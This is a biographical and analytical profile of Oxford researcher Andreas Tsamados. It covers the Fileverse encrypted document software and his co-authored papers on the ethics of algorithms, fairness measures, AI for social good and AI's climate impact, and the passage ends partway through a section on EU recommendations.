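# Andreas Tsamados: career and research on AI ethics, security and human control

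## Education, research posts and Fileverse

Andreas Tsamados is a researcher at the University of Oxford who works on the ethics and security of artificial intelligence (AI) and on how people can keep control of AI systems in use. He also co-founded Fileverse, a company that makes encrypted software for writing and sharing documents. His academic publications, nearly all co-authored, include a 2021 review of the ethics of algorithms and later papers on AI for social good, climate change and national security.

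### From war studies to a doctorate on AI

Before turning to AI, Tsamados studied military affairs. He took a BA in the Department of War Studies at King's College London, with a thesis on the cyber strategy of the Strategic Support Force, then the arm of China's People's Liberation Army responsible for cyber and space operations. The fullest account of these early studies is *Andreas Tsamados*, a profile on the website of Grand Union DTP, the partnership that later funded his doctorate. He then took a master's degree at the Oxford Internet Institute, finishing in 2020, according to the institute, with a thesis on the threat that language models pose to governments' online public consultations.

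The Oxford Internet Institute (2025) describes itself as a multidisciplinary research and teaching department of the university that studies how the digital world develops. Tsamados stayed there for a doctorate, joining the 2021 cohort of the Grand Union Doctoral Training Partnership, which distributes doctoral funding from the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), Britain's public funder of social science. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the research arm of the Ministry of Defence, was also involved in the award. Tsamados (2024) acknowledges both bodies in the funding note to a paper on human control of AI, without giving the amount or specifying what Dstl contributed.

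The defence connection fits the thesis, which is about human control of AI in computer network operations, meaning defending computer networks and spying on or attacking those of others. The connection is not hidden, but it matters when reading the later security papers.

There is no sign yet that Oxford has awarded Tsamados the doctorate. Efstathiou (2026) wrote in *Fileverse*, a feature for the magazine WIRED Greece, that he was still completing it as of 22 June, and a search for a deposited thesis finds none.

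### The Digital Ethics Lab

Much of Tsamados's published work came out of the Digital Ethics Lab, a research group at the Oxford Internet Institute. Frequent co-authors included Luciano Floridi, a philosopher known for work on the ethics of information, who led the lab; Mariarosaria Taddeo, its deputy director, who studies the ethics of AI in defence; and Josh Cowls, a doctoral researcher at the institute. The Portobello Bookshop lists Cowls and Jessica Morley, another doctoral researcher, as the contributors to the lab's 2020 yearbook.

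It is unclear whether Tsamados held a paid research post with the group or collaborated without one between finishing his master's and starting his doctorate. The institute and the Grand Union partnership both describe him as a doctoral researcher, and neither gives dates for any earlier job at the lab. He was already publishing in 2021, the year his doctoral cohort began, and a computer-science bibliography, *Andreas Tsamados*, lists at least seven papers he wrote or co-wrote between then and 2024.

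Floridi later left for Yale University, where there is now a Digital Ethics Center. Tsamados and Taddeo stayed in Oxford, and the three kept working together, though no longer in one department. *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) lists Floridi at the Yale centre and the other two at the Oxford Internet Institute, with Taddeo also at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Taddeo is the co-author whose work is closest to Tsamados's own subject of AI in security.

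He also collected a varied set of smaller awards. Grand Union DTP lists, without dates:

- a fellowship on AI in security from Google Europe
- a fellowship on AI and the climate crisis from the Vodafone Institute for Society and Communication
- a grant from the Minderoo-Oxford Challenge Fund in AI Governance
- a grant from the Justice, Equity and Technology Project at the London School of Economics
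- a grant from Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform for open-source software
- a scholarship from Mansfield College, Oxford
- a Dean's Award from King's College London

The Google fellowship is a curious item in the light of what came later, since Fileverse sets out to replace Google's office software.

The institute and the partnership both say in their profiles that Tsamados is currently developing the *Algorithmic Resistance Cookbook*, a guide to using data-driven tools against intrusive and repressive uses of algorithms. Neither profile gives a publication date.

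His public talks reflect the same two interests. According to Oxford Talks, he hosted an online panel on internet freedom on 1 February 2023 and spoke at Kellogg College, Oxford, on the history of cryptography in war on 23 February 2024. The panel was probably the one mentioned in Filecoin Foundation's *Dev Grant Spotlight* (2023), which included a co-founder of the anonymity network Tor and the director of the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. In November 2024 he gave a twenty-minute talk on decentralised collaboration at Devcon, a conference for Ethereum blockchain developers. Devcon's *Andreas Tsamados* introduces him as both co-founder of Fileverse and a doctoral researcher.

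### What Fileverse does

Fileverse began with Fileverse Solo, a file-sharing tool for people who already had a crypto wallet, the software that holds the keys to a blockchain account. The company initially promised that users could store and share files with the wallet alone, without giving a name or email address. Fileverse Portal, a shared workspace for groups, came next. In July 2024 the company released ddocs, a document editor much like Google Docs, and it has since added a spreadsheet. Fileverse now presents the suite as an open-source alternative to Google Workspace, Notion and Microsoft 365, and users no longer need a wallet.

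The software looks familiar on purpose. Where it departs from Google's model is in who holds the encryption keys and where the files sit.

Most online editors encrypt documents, but the provider keeps the keys and its servers can open the files. Fileverse's *dDocs.new* describes Google Docs this way. With end-to-end encryption, the user's device encrypts the document before sending it, and only people the user has authorised can decrypt it. A provider without the keys cannot scan the text for advertising, use it to train AI or give an outsider a readable copy. Fileverse's *End-to-End Encrypted Google Docs Alternative for Privacy (2026)* bases its case mainly on what a system is technically able to do with a document, rather than on the intentions of the company running it.

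By default, the editor keeps each document in the browser's own database on the user's device, so it works offline and without an account. A user who wants to share the document or open it on a second device can send the encrypted file to the InterPlanetary File System (IPFS), a peer-to-peer network in which many computers store files and pass them on. IPFS identifies each file by a hash, a short string that is computed from the file's contents and changes if they change. Because the hash doesn't depend on which server holds the file, any computer with a copy can supply it.

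Fileverse also has to keep track of the hashes and of who may open each document. It does this with a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. In an interview for The Block's *Fileverse unveils Google Documents competitor ddocs* (2024), Tsamados described the contract as a registry that holds the list of a user's documents and the permissions to view or edit them. Collaborators show that they have permission through a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a fact without revealing anything else, so they don't have to tell Fileverse who they are. Users can guard against losing access to their accounts by giving fragments of a recovery code to up to five people.

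All this is supposed to let the software pass what the company calls the walkaway test. If Fileverse shut down, a user with a backup key could go to a static web page, fetch the encrypted files from IPFS and decrypt them on their own machine.

The design deals with the keys, but less completely with storage, because IPFS can supply a file only while some computer on the network still holds it. Fileverse has run its own nodes and also hired a hosting service, web3.storage, which quotes Tsamados as saying the service is key to supporting the software and letting it grow. Users depend on these hosts less than Google users depend on Google, since another host can take over the same files under the same hashes. But a user who wants to be sure of having their files after leaving Fileverse needs to keep a copy or pay someone to keep one.

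In October 2024, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin endorsed ddocs in a post that Fileverse reproduces in *dDocs*. He praised the editor's privacy and its support for common file formats, and added that Fileverse was still working towards making it run entirely between users' devices, including its live collaboration features.

The company has published its code and reports independent audits by Nethermind, Dedalo and X41 D-Sec. This is better evidence than a privacy policy that the encryption works as described.

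### Founders, dates and money

The Block and the investment firm Castle Island Ventures call Tsamados the founder of Fileverse, while Filecoin Foundation, web3.storage and Devcon call him a co-founder, which is the safer term. Castle Island Ventures' podcast *Andreas Tsamados (Fileverse) on Decentralized File Sharing (EP.488)* covers his path from academia to the company. He also appeared with Vijay Krishnavanshi on another podcast, Epicenter's *Fileverse*, though Epicenter does not give Krishnavanshi's position.

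The starting date is less clear. Efstathiou writes that Tsamados had devoted himself to the problem for two and a half years by June 2026, which implies a start around the end of 2023. An Ethereum application listing, *Fileverse*, gives 2024 as the founding year, but the entry is for ddocs. Both dates are too late for the project as a whole, which was under way by 2022 at the latest. The Block traces the launch to crowdfunding rounds that year, and by April 2023 Filecoin Foundation reported more than 6,000 users of a first test version. Tsamados may have meant the period after the company raised money from investors, when ddocs was in development, which would fit Efstathiou's two and a half years.

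Efstathiou doesn't mention that investment. In his account, the team released its first tools without large funding rounds and added a donate button, and more than 15,000 users then gave over $300,000 within a few months. The original report of the investment, Sandor's (2023) *Web3-Powered File Management App Raises $1.5M to Offer Alternative to Google*, appeared on the cryptocurrency news site CoinDesk on 17 October 2023. Fileverse had raised $1.5 million in a pre-seed round, the earliest stage of investment in a start-up. Gnosis Chain, the blockchain Fileverse was built on, and the venture capital firm Factor led the round. Other backers included the wallet company Safe and Balaji Srinivasan, a former executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase.

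The two accounts can both be true if the donations came first, as the dates suggest. But the investors put in about five times as much as the donors, so a history that mentions only the donate button is misleading. The early money also came from organisations as well as individuals. Sandor reported that Fileverse had raised some $280,000 in grants and donations in 2022, from givers including the venture capital firm a16z, several blockchain organisations and members of the Gitcoin community. This may be largely the same money as Efstathiou's $300,000, counted differently.

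Fileverse's early page gives two donor counts, 7,300 and 13,000, presumably from different dates. Filecoin Foundation reported more than 14,000 donors in April 2023, over a year before ddocs existed, so most of them were supporting the older file-sharing tool. Gitcoin also encourages small donations by topping them up from a central fund, based on the number of donors as well as the amount they give. In one round, according to Gitcoin's *Fileverse*, 113 people gave a total of $528, an average of less than $5 each, and the project received another $1,999 in matching funds. Having thousands of such donors is good evidence of goodwill among Ethereum users, but weaker evidence that people will pay for an office suite.

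### The case against a European Google

Tsamados's argument for Fileverse is political as well as technical. In the manifesto on its website, the company says that over three billion people have traded away digital rights for the comfort of free online workspaces controlled by one company. It says the problem has been made worse by foundation models, which are AI models trained on very large datasets and adaptable to many tasks, because they give companies another reason to collect data. In The Blockchain Socialist's *All my friends hate Google Docs with Andreas Tsamados*, a podcast recorded at Devcon in 2024, Tsamados discussed radical political groups' reliance on Google Docs.

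By 2026 European governments had come to share this worry, for their own reasons. Tsamados told Efstathiou that Donald Trump had been a catalyst, bringing together concerns about American technology companies that had been growing for years. Tsamados disagrees with the usual European proposal to build local companies that could compete with the American and Chinese platforms: "Replacing one monopoly with another doesn't actually solve the problem." He thinks the problem is having to trust any central company. Wherever it is based, such a company can lock users in, and when its servers fail, everyone who relies on them is stuck. He wants what he calls self-sovereignty, in which people and organisations keep control of their data without a central intermediary.

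This argument seems right about lock-in and outages. It is less convincing about law, since part of a European provider's appeal is that European courts and regulators can hold it to account, which would be worth something even if the provider were a monopoly. Fileverse's encryption partly answers this objection, because a company that cannot read its users' files cannot give readable copies to any government, European or American. Tsamados also told Efstathiou that two governments, which he did not name, were testing Fileverse's tools, and that more and more European start-ups were getting in touch. Both claims come from the company, and the English version of the article is a translation on Fileverse's blog.

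Efstathiou asked Tsamados whether a team of ten could compete with Google, noting that most people who have taken on monopolies have failed. Tsamados answered, with what Efstathiou describes as a sly smile, that if growth continued at its present rate, Google would start to panic within two years and use more aggressive tactics to squeeze Fileverse. Efstathiou gives no growth rate, and one may be hard to obtain. When ddocs launched in 2024, Tsamados told The Block that the team had little information on how many people were using it, and that this was by design.

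Tsamados has a better answer in the walkaway test than in the forecast. Start-up software is normally risky to adopt because the company may fail, but Fileverse has reduced that risk by letting users recover their documents if it does. The design cannot bring over the colleagues with whom those users share documents, most of whom already have Google.

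## The 2021 review of the ethics of algorithms

*The ethics of algorithms* (Tsamados, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2021) surveys research on the ethical problems that algorithms cause and on proposed remedies. Tsamados, the first of the seven authors, had finished his master's degree the year before. He and his colleagues wrote the first version in July 2020 and posted it that September on SSRN, a server for research papers, where it has been downloaded 3,023 times. The journal *AI & Society* published the paper online on 20 February 2021, and Springer reprinted it as a book chapter in November.

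### The 2016 map and the new search

In 2016, Brent Mittelstadt and colleagues at the Digital Ethics Lab surveyed the field and sorted concerns about algorithms into six kinds. Tsamados and his colleagues kept these categories in their 2021 review and added newer research.

The map follows the steps by which an algorithm contributes to a decision. The algorithm first turns data into evidence for a conclusion, such as that a patient is likely to recover. The evidence then leads to an action, such as giving or withholding treatment. If the action does harm, someone has to work out what went wrong and who is responsible.

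Three of the six concerns are epistemic, meaning they are about the quality of the evidence, which may be inconclusive, inscrutable or misguided. Two are normative, meaning they are about the effects of the action, which may be unfair or may transform people's autonomy and privacy. The last is traceability, the ability to find the cause of a harm and who is responsible for it. It belongs to both groups because poor evidence and complicated chains of action can each hide the cause.

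To find the newer research, the authors searched Scopus, Web of Science, PhilPapers and Google Scholar for work published between November 2016 and March 2020. They report finding 4,891 unique papers, from which they chose 180 for full review after reading titles and abstracts. They rejected 62 of those as off-topic and kept 118. They then added 37 articles and books, some from the bibliographies of the 118 and some that they agreed would help. The numbers are the same in the published article and in the manuscript of *The Ethics of Algorithms*.

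The figure of 4,891 is hard to reconcile with the review's table of search results. One search of Web of Science, for algorithms and discrimination, returned 4,730 papers, so the other fifteen searches could have added only 161, though four of them returned more than 2,500 each. The authors probably removed some papers before counting, perhaps when they limited the search to English-language journal articles and conference papers, but they don't describe such a step. They also looked at only the first 100 of about 93,000 results on Google Scholar. This doesn't undermine the review's arguments, but another team would struggle to repeat the search and find the same 118 papers.

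### Evidence that is weak, hidden or biased

Inconclusive evidence is a particular problem with machine learning, in which software derives its rules from data. Such software usually finds correlations, not causes. It may also find patterns that come from how someone assembled the data. In Simpson's paradox, for example, a trend that holds within each of several groups can reverse when an analyst combines them. The review's example of inconclusive evidence is software that predicts how hospital patients will fare. It can use vital signs and the past success of treatments, but not a patient's will to live, which may also affect recovery.

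More data will not necessarily help, because a larger dataset offers more chances of finding a coincidental pattern. If the data reflect long-standing racial inequality, more of the same data will reflect it too. The review recommends independent checks on data, keeping the data so that others can reproduce the results, and auditing.

Weak evidence does more damage when people mistake it for strong evidence. Computer output looks objective, and experienced professionals may accept it over their own judgement, a tendency called automation bias. A doctor who knows that a patient has lost the will to live might still defer to an optimistic prediction. Giving a person the final decision is therefore not enough of a safeguard if that person tends to accept the output. The authors think a poor understanding of how algorithms produce their results makes the problem worse.

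The authors next discuss inscrutable evidence, which nobody can properly examine. Some models are too large for a person to interpret, some are company secrets, and some change too often. Google, for example, continually revises its main search algorithm, so anyone affected by it would have to keep relearning how it works, which is impossible for most people. One remedy the authors discuss is a standard datasheet for each dataset, like those that accompany electronic components, recording where the data came from and what they are suitable for. Others are software for testing algorithms, and explanations of either the model as a whole or its treatment of a particular user.

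Tsamados and his co-authors treat transparency as a "pro-ethical condition", an idea they borrow from Floridi and Matteo Turilli, meaning that it can help or hinder ethical conduct but is not good in itself. Too much information can overwhelm users and leave them understanding less. Publishing an algorithm's criteria also helps people to game it, and those with better digital skills will do so most easily, which creates a new inequality. In medicine, effort spent on explaining a model might do more good if spent on making it accurate. The practical advice that follows is to ask which information a particular person needs, and for what purpose, before demanding that a company disclose everything.

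Misguided evidence leads to unwanted bias. Tsamados and his co-authors define bias neutrally, as a deviation from a standard, and trace it to how people use an algorithm as well as to the data. A system that allocates care sensibly in a research hospital may do badly in a rural clinic because the clinic lacks the hospital's resources. Testing the system in several settings before deployment can expose such errors, and publishing the model and its data lets outsiders look for others.

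Deleting race or gender from the data is a less reliable remedy, since a postcode can stand in for race. Developers can sometimes do better by deliberately introducing a second bias to offset the first. The review also cites a warning from Andrew Selbst and colleagues that the best solution to a problem may not involve technology, which developers easily forget.

### When fairness measures clash

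With unfair outcomes, the difficulty starts with defining fairness. The authors cite a count of up to 21 definitions and concentrate on four:

- anti-classification, under which decisions do not explicitly use protected characteristics such as race, or proxies for them
- classification parity, under which error rates are equal across groups
- calibration, under which a given score or flag means the same probability in every group
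- statistical parity, under which the average predicted probability is equal across groups

Tsamados and his co-authors define calibration circularly, as how well calibrated an algorithm is between groups, so this report uses the usual wording. They say the four measures are generally incompatible but do not work through an example.

In this example with invented numbers, a bank uses a test to flag loan applicants who will fail to repay. It assesses two groups of 100 applicants, with 50 future defaulters in group A and 20 in group B. In both groups, the test flags 80% of the future defaulters and 20% of everyone else.

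| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Future defaulters | 50 | 20 |
| Defaulters flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Others wrongly flagged | 10 | 16 |
| All flags | 50 | 32 |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 50% |

The test meets classification parity because reliable applicants in both groups have a 20% risk of being wrongly flagged. But it fails on calibration, because a flag is right 80% of the time in group A and only half the time in group B. A loan officer who treats all flags alike will therefore be too hard on group B. The bank could raise group B's figure to 80% by cutting its wrong flags from 16 to 4. Reliable applicants would then have a 5% risk of a wrong flag in group B and a 20% risk in group A, so the test would no longer meet classification parity. As long as the test catches the same share of defaulters in both groups, it can satisfy both measures only if the groups have equal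 default rates or it never flags anyone wrongly.

The bank cannot use arithmetic to decide which measure it should prefer. The authors think the choice depends on context, and that ignoring a protected characteristic is sometimes unfair. Women reoffend less often than men, so a court tool that leaves out gender will rate women as riskier than they are.

They discuss two ways of improving fairness. An outside body could hold the sensitive data and use them to look for discrimination, or communities and practitioners could build up a shared record of practical experience. The first has a clear advantage because filling in a table like the one above requires knowing who belongs to which group, and many companies avoid collecting that information. Neither would change the reasons one group has more defaulters. Tsamados and his co-authors accept this, saying that fairness measures are often completely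 inadequate for groups that are already disadvantaged.

### Privacy, autonomy and agency laundering

The concern about transformative effects is that algorithms gradually change how much control people have over their choices and information. The authors' main example is the recommender system, which suggests songs, products or friends. It profiles each user partly from the behaviour of similar people, so it can build a detailed profile of someone who gives away very little. The authors conclude that individuals cannot have privacy unless groups have it too.

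Tsamados and his co-authors discuss participatory design as one remedy, in which the people affected by a system help to design it and can challenge its decisions. Another is differential privacy, a set of mathematical methods for publishing or analysing data while revealing almost nothing about any one person in the data. Facebook and the research body Social Science One used it to release data on 38 million web addresses that people had shared publicly on Facebook.

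Differential privacy works well for hiding whether a particular person is in the data, but it does not prevent group profiling, because an analyst can still learn what people of a certain age or neighbourhood tend to do. The review discusses neither this gap nor end-to-end encryption, the approach Tsamados later took with Fileverse.

The central idea in the review's discussion of traceability is agency laundering, Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham's term for distancing oneself from a morally suspect action by blaming the algorithm, whether or not one intended the action. In the example given, reporters from the investigative newsroom ProPublica found that Facebook offered advertisers an openly antisemitic audience category with over 2,200 members. Facebook suggested further categories to enlarge the audience and approved the reporters' advertisement with minor changes. After ProPublica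 published its findings, Facebook explained that algorithms had created the categories from what users typed into their profiles, and that it had never intended this. The explanation may well have been true, but Facebook had still built the system, sold the advertising and approved the advertisement.

Automation bias and agency laundering can reinforce each other. If a clinician defers to a doubtful recommendation, both the clinician and the hospital can later blame the computer.

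The authors consider separate ethics bodies as a remedy but doubt that any single committee could do the job. DeepMind Health, the medical arm of Google's AI company, had an independent review panel with free access to the company until Google ended it in 2019. The authors give more space to Floridi's proposal that everyone who causally contributed to a harm should be fully responsible by default, unless there is reason to excuse them. Intention would not matter, and the purpose would be to correct mistakes rather than to punish. This would make agency laundering much harder, but it would be less helpful to a victim seeking compensation, who needs to know which of the many responsible parties should pay.

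### From the review to ethics-based auditing

The review has no section on auditing, but the authors mention it several times. They recommend it for finding unfair outcomes and unintended consequences, and describe tools for testing and auditing algorithms as new but potentially promising.

Three of the seven authors soon developed the idea with Jakob Mökander, another researcher at the institute. Their paper, *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, Morley and colleagues, 2021), was written without Tsamados. Ethics-based auditing is a structured check of whether the past or present behaviour of a person, organisation or system is consistent with chosen principles. The paper cites the review for the risks of automated decisions, such as weakening human control and removing human responsibility.

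Mökander and colleagues combine three kinds of audit. A functionality audit examines the reasons behind a system's decisions, a code audit examines its source code, and an impact audit measures its effects. They want these audits to continue throughout a system's development and use. The auditor may work for the same organisation but must be independent of its normal chain of command. Like Tsamados and colleagues, they do not regard full transparency as a goal. An auditor can inspect confidential material and report on it without making it public, as long as the steps of the audit are open to scrutiny.

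The weak point is that Mökander and colleagues let the organisation choose its own principles. They think the definition of fairness it picks matters less than whether it announces and justifies its choice publicly. The bank in the illustration above could pick classification parity and pass its audit, although it would fail one based on calibration. Mökander and colleagues warn against "ethics shopping", in which organisations select principles that suit what they already do. Public justification makes this easier to spot, but a voluntary audit gives an outsider no power to insist on a different measure. Mökander and colleagues also propose revoking the licences of both auditors and system owners when systems fail, which would require an authority to issue them.

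### A map from before generative AI

Tsamados and colleagues conclude that the 2016 map has held up over time, but their search did not test it severely. Apart from "ethics", the search terms were traceability, fairness, autonomy, accountability or responsibility, transparency or its opposites, and discrimination, which are close to the map's own categories. A search with these terms readily finds papers that fit the map but is poor at finding a seventh concern. The researchers were also judging their own group's work. They do identify one omission, the use of AI for social good, which they add in the conclusion.

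Searching only in English also limited the review. The authors look beyond the West by discussing the Beijing AI Principles, a set of guidelines from Chinese companies and universities, but their search could not show how Chinese-language researchers debate the principles.

The date of the search matters more, because it ended in March 2020, two months before OpenAI announced GPT-3, the language model that led to ChatGPT. The authors discuss generative models, which produce text, images or other content, mainly as a remedy. They suggest using them to create artificial faces to make facial recognition datasets more diverse. They mention language models only briefly, as an example of software that reproduces male-dominated text.

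Many problems with today's chatbots still fit the map. When a chatbot confidently states an invented fact, it gives the user inconclusive evidence, which automation bias makes the user more likely to believe. Chatbots can also repeat stereotypes, and even their developers cannot fully explain their answers. But the map is built around algorithms that produce evidence for decisions, and people often use generative models for other purposes. If someone uses a model to imitate a relative's voice and steal money, the model has worked as its user intended. Such deliberate misuse has no clear place among the six concerns. It could count as a transformative effect, but that category would then cover almost any harm.

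AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision, are also hard to fit into the review's map of ethical concerns. An agent gathers evidence, acts on it and uses the result to choose its next action, often before anyone has checked the first step. Traceability is the concern that applies best to agents. Floridi was already writing about harms that arise from networks of people and machines in which no single participant did anything wrong, and agents that pass tasks to one another form such a network. But traceability mostly helps after the harm is done. "The ethics of algorithms: key problems and solutions" does mention, when discussing users' autonomy, that the autonomy of algorithms should be limited and reversible. That point deserves its own category when software can send money or delete files.

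## Papers on AI for social good, climate change and government strategy

The 2021 review identified AI for social good as the one gap in its map, and some of its authors were already working on the subject. Cowls, Tsamados, Taddeo and Floridi published a paper on it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on 17 February 2021, three days before the review came out. The paper offered a definition of AI for social good, a benchmark for judging it and a public database of projects. The same four then wrote two papers on climate change, which AI can both help address and make worse.

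### What counts as social good

The authors wanted a definition because good intentions had not reliably produced good results. IBM built software to help treat cancer but trained it on synthetic data and American medical protocols. It gave wrong diagnoses, and hospitals rejected it. Another version of the system, designed to identify biological mechanisms, helped engineering students solve design problems. Because this success was unplanned, nobody knew how to repeat it. In other cases, there may be a cheaper or safer remedy that doesn't involve AI.

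They define AI for social good by its outcomes. It means designing, developing and using AI in ways that help prevent, reduce or solve problems affecting people or nature, or that enable socially preferable or environmentally sustainable developments. It must do this without introducing new kinds of harm or worsening existing inequalities.

Taken literally, the last condition is very hard to meet. A system that protects a forest still uses electricity, and a diagnostic tool that saves many patients will sometimes misdiagnose one. When the authors collected projects, they relaxed the condition and accepted those with "no or minimal evidence" of side effects. This is more workable, but the definition gives no method for deciding how much harm is tolerable.

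Tsamados and his co-authors chose the Sustainable Development Goals as their benchmark, though they accept that AI can also do good outside them. The United Nations General Assembly set these 17 goals, which include ending hunger and providing clean water, in 2015. Governments have already agreed on them, so researchers who use them don't have to defend their own idea of what is good. The goals also come with 169 more specific targets and established ways of measuring progress, and sorting projects by goal shows funders which problems they are neglecting.

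### What a count of projects can show

Between July 2018 and November 2020, the authors searched academic databases, government press releases, patent filings and existing collections of projects. To enter their database, a project had to address at least one goal, actually use AI rather than merely advertise it, have been used in the field for at least six months, and have documented positive impact. They excluded projects run solely by companies with entirely proprietary systems. They ended up with 108 projects, from sources in English, Spanish and French.

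Every goal had at least one project. Health had the most, while gender equality, peace and justice, and international partnerships each had fewer than five. The authors suggest that AI suits problems that can be stated formally, such as how to allocate energy or water. Most projects also adapt existing tools, and more such tools exist for medicine than for gender equality.

Projects came from five continents, with 25 in South America, where health, education and inequality were the main concerns. The 28 climate projects were more geographically concentrated, with only four in the global South, in Argentina, Peru and Chile. The authors warn that projects designed and funded in one part of the world may not meet needs elsewhere.

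A count like this is good evidence of where people are using AI but weak evidence of what they achieve. A system that tracks forests worldwide and a trial in one town each count once, and the proof of impact could be a newspaper article or a website. Because the authors admitted only projects with reported success, nobody can use the database to work out a success rate or compare successes with failures. The authors acknowledge that much of the impact was local or at an early stage. They also find it encouraging that so many climate projects met such strict criteria, which is less convincing because they don't say how many they rejected.

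*Funding AI for Good* (2025) is about the earlier stage when funders decide what to support. It uses previous research to argue that useful innovation needs an understanding of local circumstances as well as technical skill, and that a bias towards the technology produces projects with no real benefit. A project with no real benefit could still have a website and have spent six months in the field. A later dataset, described in HIIG's *Artificial intelligence with purpose* (2025), covers AI projects that put social value before profit. Selecting projects by purpose is easier than selecting them by results, as the Oxford group did, but it reveals even less about their effects.

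In *The AI gambit*, Cowls, Tsamados and colleagues (2021) raised doubts about their own benchmark. They compared their count of 28 climate projects with the counts in other collections. The UN's telecommunications agency listed nine and a think tank five, while a search of a European database of funded research returned 122, in fields that included wine growing and galactic astronomy. The totals depend heavily on the rules for inclusion. The UN goals also fit climate projects badly, because progress on them is a matter of national policy. One indicator is the number of countries with disaster-reduction strategies, and it is hard to see how anyone could attribute a change in that number to a single piece of software.

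### AI as a climate gambit

*The AI Gambit*, to which Cowls and Tsamados contributed equally, appeared in the journal *AI & Society* on 18 October 2021. Cowls and colleagues borrow the chess term for sacrificing a piece to gain a better position, and use it to mean accepting some extra emissions and ethical risk in return for a better response to climate change. According to the preprint, the Vodafone Institute fellowship supported both men's work on the paper.

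The other climate paper, *AI and the Climate Emergency*, lists Taddeo as first author and Tsamados as second, and makes the same two-sided argument with 14 recommendations. *The AI gambit* presents the evidence at greater length. Grand Union DTP says Tsamados has published in the environmental journal *One Earth*, apparently referring to *AI and the Climate Emergency*.

Researchers have used AI to forecast El Niño, rainfall and wildfires, and to label climate data faster than people can. Others have used it to predict how much energy buildings will need, manage electricity grids and decide where to put charging stations for electric cars. The largest estimate in the paper, from a 2018 report by Microsoft and the consultancy PwC, is that environmental uses of AI could cut greenhouse gas emissions by 1.5% to 4% by 2030, compared with business as usual. Microsoft sells AI, so it is not a neutral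 source. Cowls and colleagues concede that many of the studies they cite were computer simulations or small trials.

They say Google and Microsoft have used AI to make their data centres more efficient, with energy savings of up to 40%. But Google's 40% figure, announced in 2016, applied only to the energy used for cooling, which is part of the total.

The paper counts energy savings in the petrochemical industry as a benefit, but if lower costs lead a plant to make and sell more, some or all of the saving disappears. Whether AI reduces emissions therefore depends on prices, regulation and demand as well as on how well the software works.

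The authors think the ethical risks are milder than in medicine or criminal justice, because much climate data is about weather and land rather than people. But a system that places charging stations where people already own electric cars will favour wealthy areas and discourage people elsewhere from buying them. Systems that save energy in homes may need detailed records of when people use it. In a Vodafone Institute survey, 53% of Europeans said they would share data to help the environment only under strict data protection.

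### Estimating the emissions of GPT-3

To assess AI's environmental impact, Cowls and colleagues estimated the emissions from training GPT-3, then OpenAI's latest language model. OpenAI had published the amount of computation but not the emissions, so they used an online calculator by Alexandre Lacoste and colleagues that requires only the type of chip, hours of use, cloud provider and region.

Training took about 3.14 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. The authors assumed that each Nvidia V100 chip performed 28 trillion operations a second, which gives about 3.11 million hours of work for one chip, or 355 years. Multiplying the hours by the chip's power gives the electricity used, and multiplying that by the emissions per unit of electricity gives the carbon footprint. The authors don't state the chip's power or the emissions rate, but their answer matches a chip drawing 300 watts, for a total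 of 933,000 kilowatt-hours, and a grid that emits 0.24 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour.

The result was about 224 tonnes for a data centre in the western United States, as much as 49 typical American cars emit in a year. Location affected the result more than any other factor. The same run would have produced 942 tonnes in western South Africa, where the calculator assumes a much dirtier grid, and 93 tonnes in central France.

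The authors rightly present this as a rough estimate. A group at the University of Copenhagen, using different assumptions, had estimated about 85 tonnes. In April 2021, David Patterson and colleagues at Google and the University of California, Berkeley, estimated about 552 tonnes. This sixfold difference supports the paper's complaint about disclosure more than it supports any particular figure. The complaint is also consistent with a sample of 100 papers from the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which none reported carbon emissions and only one measured energy.

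All these estimates cover a single successful training run. Researchers usually train many models before they publish one, and the authors think OpenAI's real total may have been much higher. They attribute this to a research culture that rewards accuracy above almost everything else. In one project, Google researchers trained 12,800 neural networks to improve accuracy on a standard image test by 0.09 percentage points and speed by 5%.

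The estimate also leaves out the energy used when people run the finished model. Cowls and colleagues studied training because published research had better information about it, but they noted that running a popular model could eventually use more energy than training it. OpenAI had reported that GPT-3 could write 100 pages using about 0.4 kilowatt-hours. At that rate, writing about 233 million pages would use as much electricity as training the model did. If 100 million people each requested a page a day, the model would reach that total in less than three days.

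### Data centres since 2021

The paper's account of data centres has dated the most. By 2021, demand for computing had risen sharply, but more efficient equipment had kept electricity use almost level. The paper cites the International Energy Agency's estimate that data centres used about 1% of the world's electricity, and its 2020 view that consumption could stay nearly flat through 2022. The authors doubted that efficiency would keep up with demand, citing a European Commission forecast that data centres' energy use in the EU would rise 28% by 2030.

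In April 2025 the same agency estimated that data centres worldwide had used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and projected that they would use about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030. By the calculation above, training GPT-3 used less than a thousandth of one terawatt-hour. AI accounts for only part of the data centre totals, because data centres also store files, stream video and run ordinary business software. However, the agency named AI as the main reason for the expected growth.

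Whether using AI against climate change is worthwhile depends on the emissions it could prevent as well as the electricity it uses. *Green and intelligent the role of AI in the climate transition* (2025) estimates how far AI could cut emissions from power, food and transport, which together cause nearly half the global total, and compares this with the added emissions from data centres. The comparison is useful but lopsided, because the savings are only potential and depend on farmers, grid operators and car makers adopting the right tools, whereas data centres cause emissions whether or not anyone uses them for the climate. In *The Earth alignment principle for artificial intelligence*, Gaffney, Luers and colleagues still describe AI's environmental impact as uncertain and want its development directed towards keeping the planet stable.

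Most of the benefits described in *The AI gambit* come from specialised models that forecast rain or manage energy, while its main example of the drawbacks is a general-purpose language model. A government could support the first kind of AI and still scrutinise the second. The word "gambit" implies that gaining the benefits requires accepting the drawbacks, which is often not the case.

### Recommendations for Europe

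Cowls and colleagues addressed their advice mainly to the European Union, which was then promoting "twin transitions" to a greener and more digital economy. They thought the EU was well placed to lead, but criticised its strategy papers for assuming that the two transitions would help each other and for overlooking the trade-offs.

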